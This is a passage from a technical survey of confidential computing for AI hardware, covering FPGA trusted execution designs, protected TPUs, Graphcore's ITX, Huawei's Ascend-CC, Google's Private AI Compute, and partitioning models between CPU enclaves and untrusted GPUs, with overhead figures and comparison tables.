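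The Shield, a circuit between the accelerator and the shell, decrypts the data in step 7. It also encrypts everything the accelerator writes to the FPGA's memory, including high-bandwidth memory inside the package. NVIDIA leaves such memory in plaintext because it is hard for an attacker to reach, but on an FPGA the shell can intercept traffic to it without any physical attack.

Start-up took 5.1 seconds on a small Xilinx board, from power-on to a loaded bitstream. AWS did not let Zhao and colleagues install their boot process on its servers, so they tested only the Shield there and assumed that boot and attestation had succeeded. Zou and colleagues object that the scheme requires the manufacturer to install a private key in every chip and the developer to take part whenever a customer deploys the design.

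### Starting from the CPU's TEE

Two other designs use the CPU to authenticate the FPGA. *SGX-FPGA*, by Xia, Luo and colleagues, uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing variations. The same circuit design produces different outputs on different chips, so the outputs can identify a chip and supply keys without a secret stored on it. Before deployment, someone has to send the PUF a series of inputs, called challenges, and record its responses. A controller in an SGX enclave on the CPU later uses these challenge-response pairs to authenticate the FPGA. A monitor circuit on the FPGA then decrypts incoming data and passes it to the accelerator.

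Setting up the connection took 1.25 seconds when the application and the controller attested each other locally, and 1.64 seconds with remote attestation. Xia and colleagues report a running overhead of about 0.06 milliseconds per kilobit of data. In their measurements, protection increased the running time of a convolutional neural network from 158 to 183 milliseconds (16%) on the largest input and by 26% on one of the smaller ones, although they call the overhead negligible for heavy computation. Protection more than doubled the running time of k-means clustering, which computes less per byte, on every input.

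The larger difficulty is that each PUF is unique, so the developer needs access to the particular board that a customer will rent. Zou and colleagues also object that SGX-FPGA sends the customer its attestation report before it has checked the FPGA. The customer therefore cannot rely on that report to decide whether it is safe to upload data.

Salus, from Alibaba, avoids enrolling each board by writing a fresh secret into the bitstream at every deployment. The developer reserves a storage location in the design for this secret and gives the customer that location and a hash of the bitstream. The customer sends both to an enclave on the rented server, and that enclave passes them to a second enclave, the secure manager. The manufacturer attests the secure manager and sends it the rented FPGA's AES key. The secure manager checks the bitstream against the hash and writes a random key *K* into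 the reserved location. It then encrypts the result with the FPGA's key and hands it to the shell, which can load the encrypted file but cannot read it.

The enclave then checks what the FPGA has loaded. It sends a random number *N* with a tag calculated from *K*, *N* and the chip's identifier. The loaded circuit verifies the tag and returns a new one, calculated from *K*, *N* + 1 and the identifier. Only a circuit that contains *K* can do this. Since loading a bitstream overwrites every cell in the customer's region, an attacker cannot keep the part that holds *K* and replace the rest. The customer receives a single report after all the checks have finished.

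Salus took 18.8 seconds to start, and 73% of that time was spent editing the bitstream. Three programs took between 1.00 and 1.05 times as long with Salus as their unprotected FPGA versions. These times cannot be compared directly with ShEF's, because Salus leaves memory protection to the developer, and its machine-learning tests encrypted only the inputs, leaving the weights and outputs in plaintext. The encryption logic that Zou and colleagues added uses AES in counter mode, which hides data but does not reveal tampering. ShEF also authenticates its memory traffic, and authentication was the bottleneck in its neural-network test.

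### Can the shell read the circuit back?

FPGAs have an internal port for loading configurations, and the shell can use the same port to read the configuration memory. If the shell can read that memory after the chip has decrypted a design, encrypting the bitstream protects neither the circuit nor the keys in it. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* that ShEF is open to this attack, even though its Security Kernel monitors the ports.

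Zou and colleagues say that all earlier FPGA TEEs share this weakness, and they assume that their own, Salus, does not. Salus is secure only if the vendor releases a version of the port's logic that cannot read back, and if the provider is required to build its shell with that version. Zou and colleagues consider this feasible because the port's logic is encrypted code that the vendor can replace. They concede that it is the only feature Salus needs that off-the-shelf FPGAs lack. Their description of Salus as directly applicable to existing cloud FPGAs is therefore too strong.

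### FPGAs with a processor on the same chip

A system-on-chip (SoC) FPGA combines Arm processor cores with programmable logic, mostly for embedded devices. *BYOTee* (Armanuzzaman and Zhao, 2022) treats the Arm cores as untrusted and builds enclaves from the programmable logic. Each enclave gets its own small processor, on-chip memory and connections to peripherals. Because enclaves share no processor with each other or with the Arm cores, an attacker cannot spy on them through a shared cache. The boot chain checks the bitstream and firmware against keys in the chip's fuses, and attestation covers the bitstream, the firmware, the application, and its inputs and outputs. BYOTee suits small security-sensitive programs such as a music player with copy protection. Armanuzzaman and Zhao tested it on a low-end chip with a simple processor, so their results offer little evidence about large neural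 networks.

Other designs rely on TrustZone, which splits an Arm processor into a secure and a normal world. *T-Edge* (2024) puts a controller in the secure world that oversees reconfiguration of the FPGA and its communication with the processor. Wang and colleagues let a customer load new circuits while the system is running. Software in the secure world checks each circuit before loading it, and signals on the chip's internal bus then keep normal-world programs from using it. Mao and Chang (2025), in *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM*, add a log of every circuit that the system loads or calls. A virtual trusted platform module, a program that stores measurements in a standard format, keeps the log and runs on the user's own machine. Mao and Chang exclude physical attacks from their threat model. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, notes that TrustZone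 has known weaknesses where it meets programmable logic.

The table compares the designs with published cost figures. All four depend on the readback path being closed.

| Design | Where trust starts | What the provider can still see | Run time (unprotected = 1) | Logic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-FPGA | PUF and CPU enclave | Size and timing of encrypted transfers | 1.05–2.99 | 26% of the chip's LUTs |
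| ShEF | Keys from the manufacturer | Timing, and which blocks of memory the accelerator uses | About 1 to 3.83 | 1.4–11% of the chip's LUTs |
| Salus | CPU enclave and the chip's AES key | Timing, and any memory traffic the developer leaves unencrypted | 1.00–1.05 | 8% of the LUTs in a region covering a third of the chip |
| BYOTee | Keys in the chip's fuses | Memory that enclaves share with untrusted programs | No comparable figure | 2,232–6,778 LUTs per enclave |

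The run times come from different programs on different boards, so they do not rank the designs.

*SoK: Trusted Execution in SoC-FPGAs* (Perkins, Macht and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in the field by reviewing 27 papers, selected from 109 found in two databases for 2019 to 2024. Fifteen of the 27 serve a particular application and nine a particular feature. Only two, Keystone and HECTOR-V, present an extensible TEE, and both protect software on a RISC-V processor rather than a customer's accelerator circuit. In the survey's table of features, six papers provide attestation, nine secure boot and twelve memory protection, but only ShEF is listed under all three. The survey left out many papers on proprietary platforms, so it may understate what vendors can do.

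### A neural network inside a Shield

The most detailed figures for machine learning come from ShEF's tests with DNNWeaver, a neural-network accelerator, running a small image-recognition network called LeNet on an AWS F1 server. The Shield divides memory into chunks and stores a 16-byte authentication tag with each. The developer chooses the chunk size for each region of memory and the number of encryption and authentication circuits.

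The accelerator reads the weights in long runs and never changes them, so Zhao and colleagues divided them into chunks of 4,096 bytes. The tags then take up only 0.4% extra space. The accelerator repeatedly reads and writes the intermediate results of the network's layers in small pieces, so they divided these into chunks of 64 bytes, for which the tags add 25%.

Rewriting also creates an opening for replay. The shell could save an old chunk together with its valid tag and return both later. To prevent this, the Shield keeps a counter inside the FPGA for each chunk of intermediate results and raises it by one at every write. The tag for chunk *i* is

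tag = MAC(*i*, ciphertext, counter)

where MAC is a function that only a holder of the key can compute. An old chunk fails the check because its tag contains an old counter value. The counters for about 1 MB of intermediate results fit into 16 KB of on-chip memory. The weights need no counters, since they have no older version to replay.

With this set-up, the network took 3.20 to 3.83 times as long as without the Shield, depending on the key length and the speed of the encryption circuits. Most of the delay came from the weights. A single circuit had to authenticate each 4,096-byte chunk, using a method called HMAC, before the accelerator requested more data. Zhao and colleagues replaced this circuit with four that use PMAC, which can work on parts of a chunk in parallel. This cut the smallest slowdown from 3.20 times to 2.31 times. The largest version of the original Shield took up 7.1%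 of the FPGA's LUTs and 3.1% of its block memory.

Even after tuning, protection more than doubled this network's run time. A single convolutional layer took only 1.20 to 1.35 times as long as it did unprotected, because it had twelve sets of protection circuits working in parallel and used 11% of the LUTs. A Bitcoin miner, which needs only 76 bytes of input for a long calculation, barely slowed down. As with GPUs, the slowdown depends on how much data moves for each unit of computation, but an FPGA developer can also reduce it by using more of the chip for encryption.

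### Approving a whole job

Encrypted memory and an attested circuit do not stop faulty or hostile software from giving the accelerator the wrong instructions. On an SoC FPGA, the processor starts a matrix multiplication by writing the addresses of the inputs, weights and output into registers, then the matrix sizes, the settings and a start bit. In El-Hadedy's system this takes 12 writes. Authenticating each write does not guarantee that all the writes belong to the same job. In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the first writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another in 11,000 attempts. Every write passed its individual check, yet 8,000 of the attempts started a job that nobody had approved.

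WADJET treats the 12 writes as a unit. A separate trusted board encrypts and authenticates the complete list with a sequence number. The processor can reach the accelerator's registers only through a gate in the FPGA's logic. This gate decrypts the list into a holding buffer and checks it. If the list is intact and its number is higher than any the gate has accepted, the gate records the number as used and performs the writes.

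El-Hadedy tested the gate with a 30-layer language model that needs 210 jobs per pass. The gate let all 21,000 approved jobs through and blocked all 14,700 attempts to run an altered or already used job. El-Hadedy also proved on the gate's source code that no sequence of inputs can make it issue a write before its cipher circuit has reported a valid tag. A protected start takes about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which amounts to 0.5–1.4% of a job's run time, and the gate uses 7.45% of a small chip's LUTs. WADJET does not protect the data in memory, so a system that must keep weights or prompts secret also needs a design such as ShEF. Untrusted software must also be unable to reset or reconfigure the FPGA, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of used jobs.

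### What the tools do and what the developer must add

**Compilation.** FPGA developers describe a circuit in a hardware language or in C++. The vendor's tools translate it into logic, assign the logic to places on the chip, connect the parts and produce the bitstream. Attestation can prove that the FPGA loaded a particular bitstream, but not that the bitstream matches the source code. If the tools inserted a backdoor, the altered design would still pass attestation. ShEF and Salus assume that developers compile in a secure environment.

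AWS's process does not meet that assumption for a customer who distrusts AWS. The developer submits a compiled design, called a design checkpoint, and AWS generates the bitstream from it. In a reply to another customer, AWS says that developers encrypt the checkpoints they submit and that nobody outside AWS, including the customer, gets the finished bitstream. This protects the design from other customers, but AWS's tools still have to process it. Without the bitstream, the developer also cannot hash or encrypt it, as both ShEF and Salus require. These replies concern the older F1 servers, but according to the *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, AWS also compiles F2 images from the developer's checkpoint and encrypts and signs them.

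With partial reconfiguration, the provider loads the shell first and the customer's design later, into a region that it can rewrite while the rest of the chip keeps running. No single hash therefore describes the whole FPGA, and a measurement taken at loading can become outdated without a restart. Salus checks the design only as it loads and does not cover later replacement. It also supports only one customer region, and each additional region would need its own secure manager circuit. Mao and Chang's log covers later replacement by recording every new circuit, but it works only on SoC FPGAs.

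FPGA developers have to build protection into their designs, whereas a CUDA program can run unchanged on an H100 in confidential computing mode. With ShEF, the developer connects the accelerator to the Shield instead of the shell, divides the memory into regions, and decides which of them need replay counters. ShEF also leaves it to the developer to hide the accelerator's timing, because the right method depends on the application. With Salus, the developer adds the secure manager circuit, records where each compilation has placed the reserved key, and implements memory encryption. BYOTee automates more of the work, because its HardwareBuilder tool generates an enclave's circuits from a list of the hardware the enclave needs.

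Editing bitstreams inside an enclave can add a lot of software to the TCB. Salus does this with RapidWright, a general-purpose Java package from Xilinx, which runs on a small operating system inside the enclave. Xilinx offers no open-source tool for encrypting bitstreams, so Zou and colleagues wrote a substitute to measure how long encryption takes.

### Whether a cloud customer can buy it

Judging by its documented workflow, AWS does not offer confidential computing on its FPGA servers. It encrypts and signs customers' designs, but it also compiles them and runs the shell that carries their traffic. A customer could put a Shield-like circuit into an F2 design to hide data from the shell, but would have to trust AWS to build and load that circuit faithfully.

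It is less clear whether Microsoft, Alibaba or Google offers anything stronger. Alibaba's researchers ran Salus on a single server with a Xilinx card and simulated the manufacturer's key service on a rented cloud machine. For a commercial version, the manufacturer would have to run that service and close the readback path, and the cloud provider would have to accept bitstreams it cannot read.

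## Protected execution on TPUs and other custom AI chips

The developer of an FPGA accelerator can tailor the protection to the program, but has to build it on another company's chip, next to a shell the developer doesn't control. A company that makes its own AI chip can build the protection into the silicon. Chips that only run neural networks are also more predictable than GPUs, which makes some of the usual protection unnecessary.

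Neural-network accelerators accept a much narrower range of commands than a protected GPU, which has to stay secure whatever program the host sends it. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) point out in *GuardNN* that Google's first TPU has only a dozen instructions, five of them important. Their design, also called GuardNN, has no instruction that can write secret data outside the chip unencrypted. The host cannot learn the weights or the inputs, whatever order it issues the instructions in, so customers who only want secrecy do not have to trust its software or CPU.

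Most neural networks also access memory in the same order for every input, so the compiler can plan the chip's memory transfers in advance, and neither the addresses nor the timing depend on the data. The timing attack that Telekine demonstrated on GPUs might therefore reveal the structure of the network, which GuardNN does not try to hide, but not the contents of an image. This holds only if the chip does the same work for every input, so Hua and colleagues exclude accelerators that skip calculations based on the data. Mixture-of-experts language models probably don't meet this condition either, because they use different weights for different tokens and an observer could see which weights the chip reads.

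### Memory integrity without a tree

A chip that keeps secrets in external memory has to encrypt them and detect any changes. Processors often use AES in counter mode, which combines each block of data with a pseudorandom value calculated from a key and a counter. The counter must never repeat under the same key, or an attacker could compare two ciphertexts and learn about their contents. It therefore consists of the block's address and a version number that goes up with every write. To detect changes, the chip also stores a tag calculated from the data, the address and the version number. As with ShEF, the chip can use the tag to detect old data only if it has the current version number. ShEF keeps its counters on the FPGA and uses 16 KB of them for each megabyte of changing data. At that rate, 16 GB of such data would need 256 MB of counters, but the accelerator that Hua and colleagues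 simulated has only 24 MB of on-chip memory.

General-purpose processors keep the version numbers in external memory instead. An attacker could then restore an old block along with its old tag and version number, so the processor adds a tree of hashes. Each hash covers several entries on the level below, and the root stays on the chip, so old entries no longer match it. But a single read may now require a version number, a tag and several hashes as well as the data.

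GuardNN does without stored version numbers, and therefore without the tree. A layer of a neural network typically writes each of its results to memory once, so the whole layer can share one version number. The chip builds this number from two counters of its own:

version = (number of the input, number of the write for that input)

The third layer's results for the fifth input would get the version number (5, 3). Thousands of blocks share this version number, but each has a different address, so the full counter never repeats. The weights do not change during inference, so they can use a constant version number. In training, another counter goes up each time the weights change. The gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the weights, can reuse the version numbers of the corresponding layer results because the two are stored at different addresses.

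To decrypt a result, the chip needs the version number it used when writing that result. GuardNN lets the untrusted host supply this number, since the host already schedules the work. If the host supplies a wrong number, the data decrypts to nonsense but reveals nothing, because the chip always chooses the version numbers for writes itself.

Integrity is harder to guarantee with an untrusted host, because the host could restore old data and supply the matching old version number, and the tag would still be valid. GuardNN hashes every instruction with its operands and signs the resulting hash along with the hashes of the inputs, weights and output, so a customer who knows the correct sequence can detect the substitution afterwards. The paper on ITX, a competing design, argues that GuardNN does not guarantee integrity because the host can tamper with the schedule. GuardNN does not prevent such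 tampering, but a customer who checks the signature can still reject the output.

Hua and colleagues simulated an accelerator modelled on the first TPU and compared GuardNN with Intel's memory encryption, which uses a tree:

| | Tree-based protection | GuardNN |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory traffic, inference | 35.3% | 2.4% |
| Extra memory traffic, training | 37.8% | 2.3% |
| Run time, inference (unprotected = 1) | 1.25 | 1.01 or 1.05 |
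| Run time, training (unprotected = 1) | 1.29 | 1.01 or 1.07 |

GuardNN's average overhead is uncertain. The paper gives it as "1.05%" for inference and "1.07%" for training, but elsewhere reports that one network took 1.05 times its unprotected run time, which is an overhead of 5%. The averages may therefore be factors printed as percentages, which would make them 5% and 7%. Either way, the overhead is much lower than with the tree. GuardNN still stores tags, but each covers as much data as the accelerator moves at once, such as 512 bytes.

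Customers can also choose encryption without integrity protection, but in the simulation this hardly made GuardNN faster, so there is little reason to give up integrity. The FPGA prototype offered only encryption and was at most 3.1% slower than the same accelerator without encryption. A fourth encryption circuit would reduce the maximum slowdown to 1.9%. Hua and colleagues estimate that adding enough AES circuits to match the memory bandwidth of a chip like the first TPU would increase its area by 0.3% and its power consumption by 1.8%.

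TNPU, which Lee, Kim and colleagues presented in 2022, also protects an accelerator's external memory without an integrity tree. Hua and colleagues describe TNPU as similar to GuardNN but argue that GuardNN has a smaller TCB and lower overhead.

### Training without trusting the host

Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, built this kind of protection into a real chip, Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe the experimental features, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*. They call the chip the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. The additions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave its compute cores and memory unchanged.

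The IPU consists of 1,472 small processors called tiles, each with its own on-chip memory, for a total of about 900 MB. The tiles alternate between exchanging data and computing. While they compute, they use only on-chip memory, which always responds after the same delay. The chip therefore needs neither caches nor speculative execution, both common sources of side channels in CPUs. The host can time a whole batch but not individual layers.

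The root of trust is a separate security chip on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit. On first boot, the chip generates a random secret that never leaves it, so not even the manufacturer knows the secret. On each later boot, the chip derives its attestation key from this secret and the hashes of its firmware. Altered firmware therefore produces a different key, for which the attacker has no valid certificate.

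An earlier version of the work, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), explains in more detail how several organisations can train a model together on an untrusted server:

1. The model developer compiles the training program offline, on a trusted machine. The compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance and encrypts the finished program. It also produces a manifest, a file that describes the job.
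2. Each data provider encrypts its data with its own key. All parties upload their files to the server.
3. The server asks the security chip to set up a TEE. The security chip stops all transfers, switches the IPU into trusted mode, wipes its memory and measures its configuration. From then on, the host cannot access the tiles' memory or the IPU's settings. Only a reset ends trusted mode, and it wipes the memory again.
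4. The security chip signs a report on the IPU's configuration, the manifest and the identities of the parties. Each party checks the report and sends its keys to the security chip, encrypted so that only this chip can read them.
5. The security chip loads the keys into encryption circuits inside the IPU and starts a small loader on every tile. The loaders fetch the program from the host's memory.
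6. The tiles train the model. Checkpoints and the final model leave the IPU encrypted, and only the recipients that the parties have agreed on can decrypt the model.

The parties can go offline after step 4. They sign only the public values they use to agree on keys, not the program. The manifest contains a hash of the program, which the loaders are meant to check. The prototype's loaders did not yet check it, although the encryption would still reveal changes made by the host. A data provider who distrusts the developer can compile the same source code and compare the manifests.

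**Encrypted streams.** Code and data cross the PCIe link in frames of up to 1 KB. Each frame starts with a 16-byte initialisation vector and ends with a 16-byte tag. The compiler calculates the vector from the stream's type and number and the frame's position, so it can determine which vector each tile should receive next. Encryption circuits in the IPU check the tag and decrypt the frame at the link's full speed. The program on the tile must also check the vector, because an old or misplaced frame still has a valid tag.

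The data providers encrypt their data before uploading it, so the server's CPU only copies ciphertext and is not the bottleneck it is in NVIDIA's design. The providers can also reuse the encrypted data for other models, because the vectors do not depend on the batch size or on which tiles read the data.

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures:

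| Network | Images per second, unprotected | Images per second, with ITX | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The headline overhead of less than 5% applies only to the largest network. Setting up and closing the TEE caused 96% of the overhead, and encryption during training caused the other 4%. The overhead from set-up and closing should be negligible for training that lasts days or weeks. With protection on, the IPU was 13–17 times as fast as a 48-core virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP.

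These tests used a single IPU at reduced speed on a development board. ITX does not encrypt the links between IPUs, and an attacker with physical access could tap the connection between the IPU and the security chip. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later generation could encrypt the links and move the security functions onto the IPU. In 2023, they said ITX still needed significant work before it could become a product.

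The offline method also suits training better than it suits a public chatbot. A small, fixed group of users could each have a key in the IPU, but each encryption circuit holds only 16 keys at a time. For a large and changing group, Vaswani and colleagues propose a trusted server that receives the requests and re-encrypts them in batches. The system then needs a CPU TEE again, though it can be a small one on a different machine.

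### Protecting an existing chip with new firmware

Huawei's researchers wanted to keep the host untrusted without designing new hardware. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) criticises ITX for needing extensive hardware changes and for ruling out interactive use through software such as PyTorch. Their system runs on the Ascend 910A, a Huawei data-centre NPU, and changes only the chip's firmware, driver and supporting software. The NPU has 32 cores for neural-network arithmetic and four general-purpose Arm cores, which Ascend-CC uses for encryption.

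The model owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the NPU. The host copies the encrypted weights, programs and prompt into the NPU's memory and tells the NPU to start. The NPU then removes the host's access to that memory, checks the programs and decrypts everything in place. After the calculation, it encrypts the output with the user's key, so a dishonest model owner cannot hide the prompt in the output and retrieve it later. The host then regains access to the part of memory that holds the output.

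Even if access is blocked during the calculation, the host could still extract data because it controls what the NPU does and where it puts the results. For example, it could name the location of the weights as the output. Ascend-CC therefore records which regions of memory hold incoming data and blocks them from being copied out.

The host could also change the order of the tasks or make a task run a different program. To prevent this, the model owner computes an authentication code over the correct sequence of programs. The host sends the user a list of the memory addresses where it has placed the programs, and the user's software returns an authentication code for that list. The NPU decrypts the weights only after checking that its task queue matches the list and that the programs at those addresses match the model owner's sequence.

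The overhead was generally below 0.1% on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, it was 16% for a 50-token input and 0.9% for about 2,000 tokens. As on GPUs and FPGAs, the overhead is lower for larger models because they do far more arithmetic for each encrypted byte. Loading GPT-Neo took 50–71% longer. The Arm cores decrypt at most 6.1 GB per second, so decrypting 16 GB of weights would take at least 2.6 seconds, but only once per session.

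The tests measured single passes through a model with one request at a time. The NPU returns encrypted scores for the possible next tokens, which the host cannot read. The user's device would apparently have to choose each token and send it back, adding network delay that the 0.1% figure does not include. Ascend-CC also covers only one NPU, and the 910A's 32 GB of memory cannot hold a 70-billion-parameter model. Like the H100, Ascend-CC keeps plaintext in this memory while it works, and it does not defend against side channels.

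### What Google protects on its TPUs

Google uses protected TPUs in Private AI Compute, a commercial service announced in November 2025 that lets phones send sensitive data to Gemini models in Google's data centres. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the models run on a "hardened TPU platform", also called the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Trillium, the sixth generation of TPUs, was the first with the necessary hardware support.

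A request first reaches CPU servers that run in CVMs based on AMD SEV-SNP. They pass it over an encrypted connection to a server with TPUs, which returns the answer the same way. Google commissioned the security company NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on that review. The two documents show different levels of protection for the host, the links and attestation.

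**Isolation from the host.** Google says that administrators cannot log in to the TPU servers or run their own programs there, and that only approved software can run. At one point Google describes AMD's TEE as covering both CPU and TPU workloads, but its diagrams show the TEE only on the CPU servers. The TPU servers seem to rely on locked-down software instead of a TEE. If so, that software is part of the TCB, whereas NVIDIA's design keeps the host's software outside it. Google also mentions memory encryption but does not say whether it covers the TPU's own memory.

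Servers encrypt their traffic to each other using Google's ALTS protocol. Neither document says whether data is encrypted between a TPU and its host or between one TPU and another. It is therefore unclear whether someone with physical access could read data on the cables, which matters for large models because they need many TPUs.

**Attestation.** Each server has a Titan chip, Google's hardware root of trust. Attestation covers the software from the first replaceable code up to the operating system, and Google's own systems check the result. A central system called Borg Prime issues a signed token to each approved server, and the servers accept each other based on these tokens. The user's phone trusts a public key, and Google's key store will use the matching private key only for an approved server. The phone therefore relies on Google's check and never receives a signed report from the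 TPU.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Private AI Compute protects users well against malicious insiders, but that Google itself could still obtain their data, for instance by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies requests. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chip that processes the plaintext. However, secretly adding a circuit to a chip is much harder than falsely approving software, and attestation that outsiders can check would reveal a false approval. Private AI Compute does not yet protect against the machine's operator, whom the usual threat model for TEEs treats as the attacker.

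The review also contains little about the TPU hardware. The reviewers spent 21 of their 100 person-days on the overall architecture, including the TPU platform. The detailed work covered other parts, such as the connection protocol and the system that hides users' network addresses. Google excluded the AMD-based platform from the review. None of the 11 findings concerns the TPU itself, and none was rated above medium. The reviewers noticed that the program serving the models had settings that allowed remote memory dumps. Google said these dumps collect only metadata.

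Google publishes hashes of the programs it uses, but at the time of the review, auditors needed access to its internal systems to check them. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Google's cloud customers do not appear to have any way to attest a TPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* covers reports for confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) presented Google Cloud's new confidential computing products in June 2026, and the accelerators among them were NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud also uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Google runs its own private service on TPUs but offers NVIDIA GPUs to customers who want to verify the hardware.

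### Comparison of chips

In the table, "not documented" means that the published descriptions discussed here do not mention the protection. "Not checked" means that Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, may or may not have the protection.

| Chip | Status | Protected from the host's software | Encrypted link to the host | Encrypted links between chips | Outsiders can attest the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
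| NVIDIA H100 | Product | Yes, with a CVM | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | Product | Yes, with a CVM | Yes | Yes, up to eight GPUs | Yes |
| Graphcore GC200 with ITX | Prototype, 2020–2023 | Yes, without a CPU TEE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910A with Ascend-CC | Prototype, 2024 | Yes, without a CPU TEE | Yes | Not documented | Yes |
| Google TPU, from Trillium | In use for Private AI Compute | Administrators locked out; separation from host software not documented | Not documented | Not documented; traffic between servers is encrypted | No, Google checks it internally |
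| AWS Trainium | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

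## Protecting only part of a model or of the machine-learning pipeline

The designs described so far bring the accelerator inside the protected boundary. That isn't possible on every machine, because a phone or an older GPU server may lack suitable hardware. The alternative is to keep the sensitive part of the work in the CPU's TEE and send the rest to an untrusted accelerator.

Running the whole model in the CPU's TEE would be safer, but slow. According to *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), an unprotected GPU runs neural networks at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave. Memory can also be a limit. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives typical figures of 128 MB for the first version of SGX and 16–64 MB for TrustZone. CVMs have gigabytes of memory, so their main limit is CPU speed.

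The attacker also differs. On a rented server, the attacker is the operator, and the secret is usually the customer's data. On a phone, the attacker may be the phone's owner, and the secret is the model that an app developer has installed.

### What leaks at each stage

*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) surveys nearly 40 systems that use TEEs for machine learning. It distinguishes attacks that reconstruct the data, attacks that infer some property of it, and membership inference, which reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. Other attacks steal or tamper with the model.

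The table shows what a hostile host gains if a stage runs outside the TEE. The last row covers federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, which combines them.

| Stage left outside | What the host can learn | What the host can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The raw records | Records and labels, which corrupts the later training |
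| Training | The training data and the finished model | The model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | The new private data, directly or from the gradients | The updated weights |
| Weight loading | The complete model, even if inference is protected | The weights that the service will use |
| Inference | Inputs, answers and weights | The answers |
| Federated aggregation | Each participant's update, which can reveal that participant's data | The shared model |

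A TEE protects only what happens inside it. If someone has poisoned the training data, training inside the TEE will still use it. Predictions also have to leave the TEE, and they contain much of the information used for membership inference.

### Keeping some layers in the TEE

A neural network processes its input in layers. Layer *l* multiplies the previous layer's results by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function *f*:

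a(*l*) = f(W(*l*) × a(*l* − 1) + b(*l*))

A developer can split the network between any two layers and run one side in the TEE, depending on what needs to stay secret. The first layers' outputs still contain much of the original input, so keeping these layers in the TEE protects inputs. The last layers hold more detail specific to the training data, so keeping them in the TEE is meant to hide whether a particular record was used in training.

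*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) applied the second option to phones and similar devices. An ordinary program computes the first layers and writes the result to shared memory. A trusted program in TrustZone, which has decrypted the remaining layers' weights with a key stored there, then computes those layers and returns the prediction. During fine-tuning, gradients must also pass back from the trusted program to the ordinary one.

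The tests used a development board with 16 MB of secure memory. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, hiding only the last layer reduced the precision of a membership attack from 85% to 51%, about as good as guessing. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference. Inference with the last layer hidden took about 3% more CPU time, and training with as many layers hidden as would fit in secure memory took 10% more. A single inference with that many layers hidden took up to ten times as much CPU time, but this included starting the trusted program, which later inferences would not have to repeat.

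In their survey, Mo and colleagues estimate an extra overhead of roughly 10–20% when the partitioned work is training instead of inference. They base this on DarkneTZ and on PPFL, a system for federated learning, and attribute it to more data crossing between the TEE and the normal operating system. In DarkneTZ, some layers also modify the previous layer's data directly, so moving one of them into the TEE means moving the previous layer too.

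### Sending masked inputs to the GPU

Slalom divides the work by type of operation instead of by depth. The GPU does all the matrix multiplications, and an SGX enclave does the non-linear functions, which make up about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. The enclave has to hide each layer's input from the GPU and check the result the GPU returns.

Let the row vector *x* be the secret input of a layer and *W* its weight matrix. Slalom computes *xW* as follows:

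1. Before any request arrives, the enclave picks a random vector *r* and computes *u* = *rW*.
2. When it has *x*, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (*x* + *r*)*W*, which equals *xW* + *rW*.
4. The enclave subtracts *u*, which leaves *xW*.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, so numbers wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1. If each element of *r* is equally likely to take any value in this range, so is each element of *x* + *r*, and the GPU's operator learns nothing about *x*. This is a one-time pad, so the enclave must never use the same *r* twice. Slalom generates *r* with a cryptographic random number generator and uses *p* = 2²⁴ − 3. It also has to convert the network's fractions to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

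In a small example with *p* = 97, the input is *x* = (4, 7) and the matrix *W* has rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), so the correct answer is *xW* = (29, 39). If the enclave picks *r* = (60, 95), then *u* = *rW* mod *p* = (17, 50). The GPU receives *x* + *r* mod *p* = (64, 5), multiplies it by *W*, and returns (46, 89). The enclave subtracts *u* to get (29, 39).

If the GPU returns a wrong answer, the enclave can detect it with Freivalds' check, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To test a claim that *AB* = *C* for three *n* × *n* matrices, the enclave picks a random vector *s* and compares *A*(*Bs*) with *Cs*. This takes 3*n*² multiplications, while the usual way of calculating *AB* takes *n*³.

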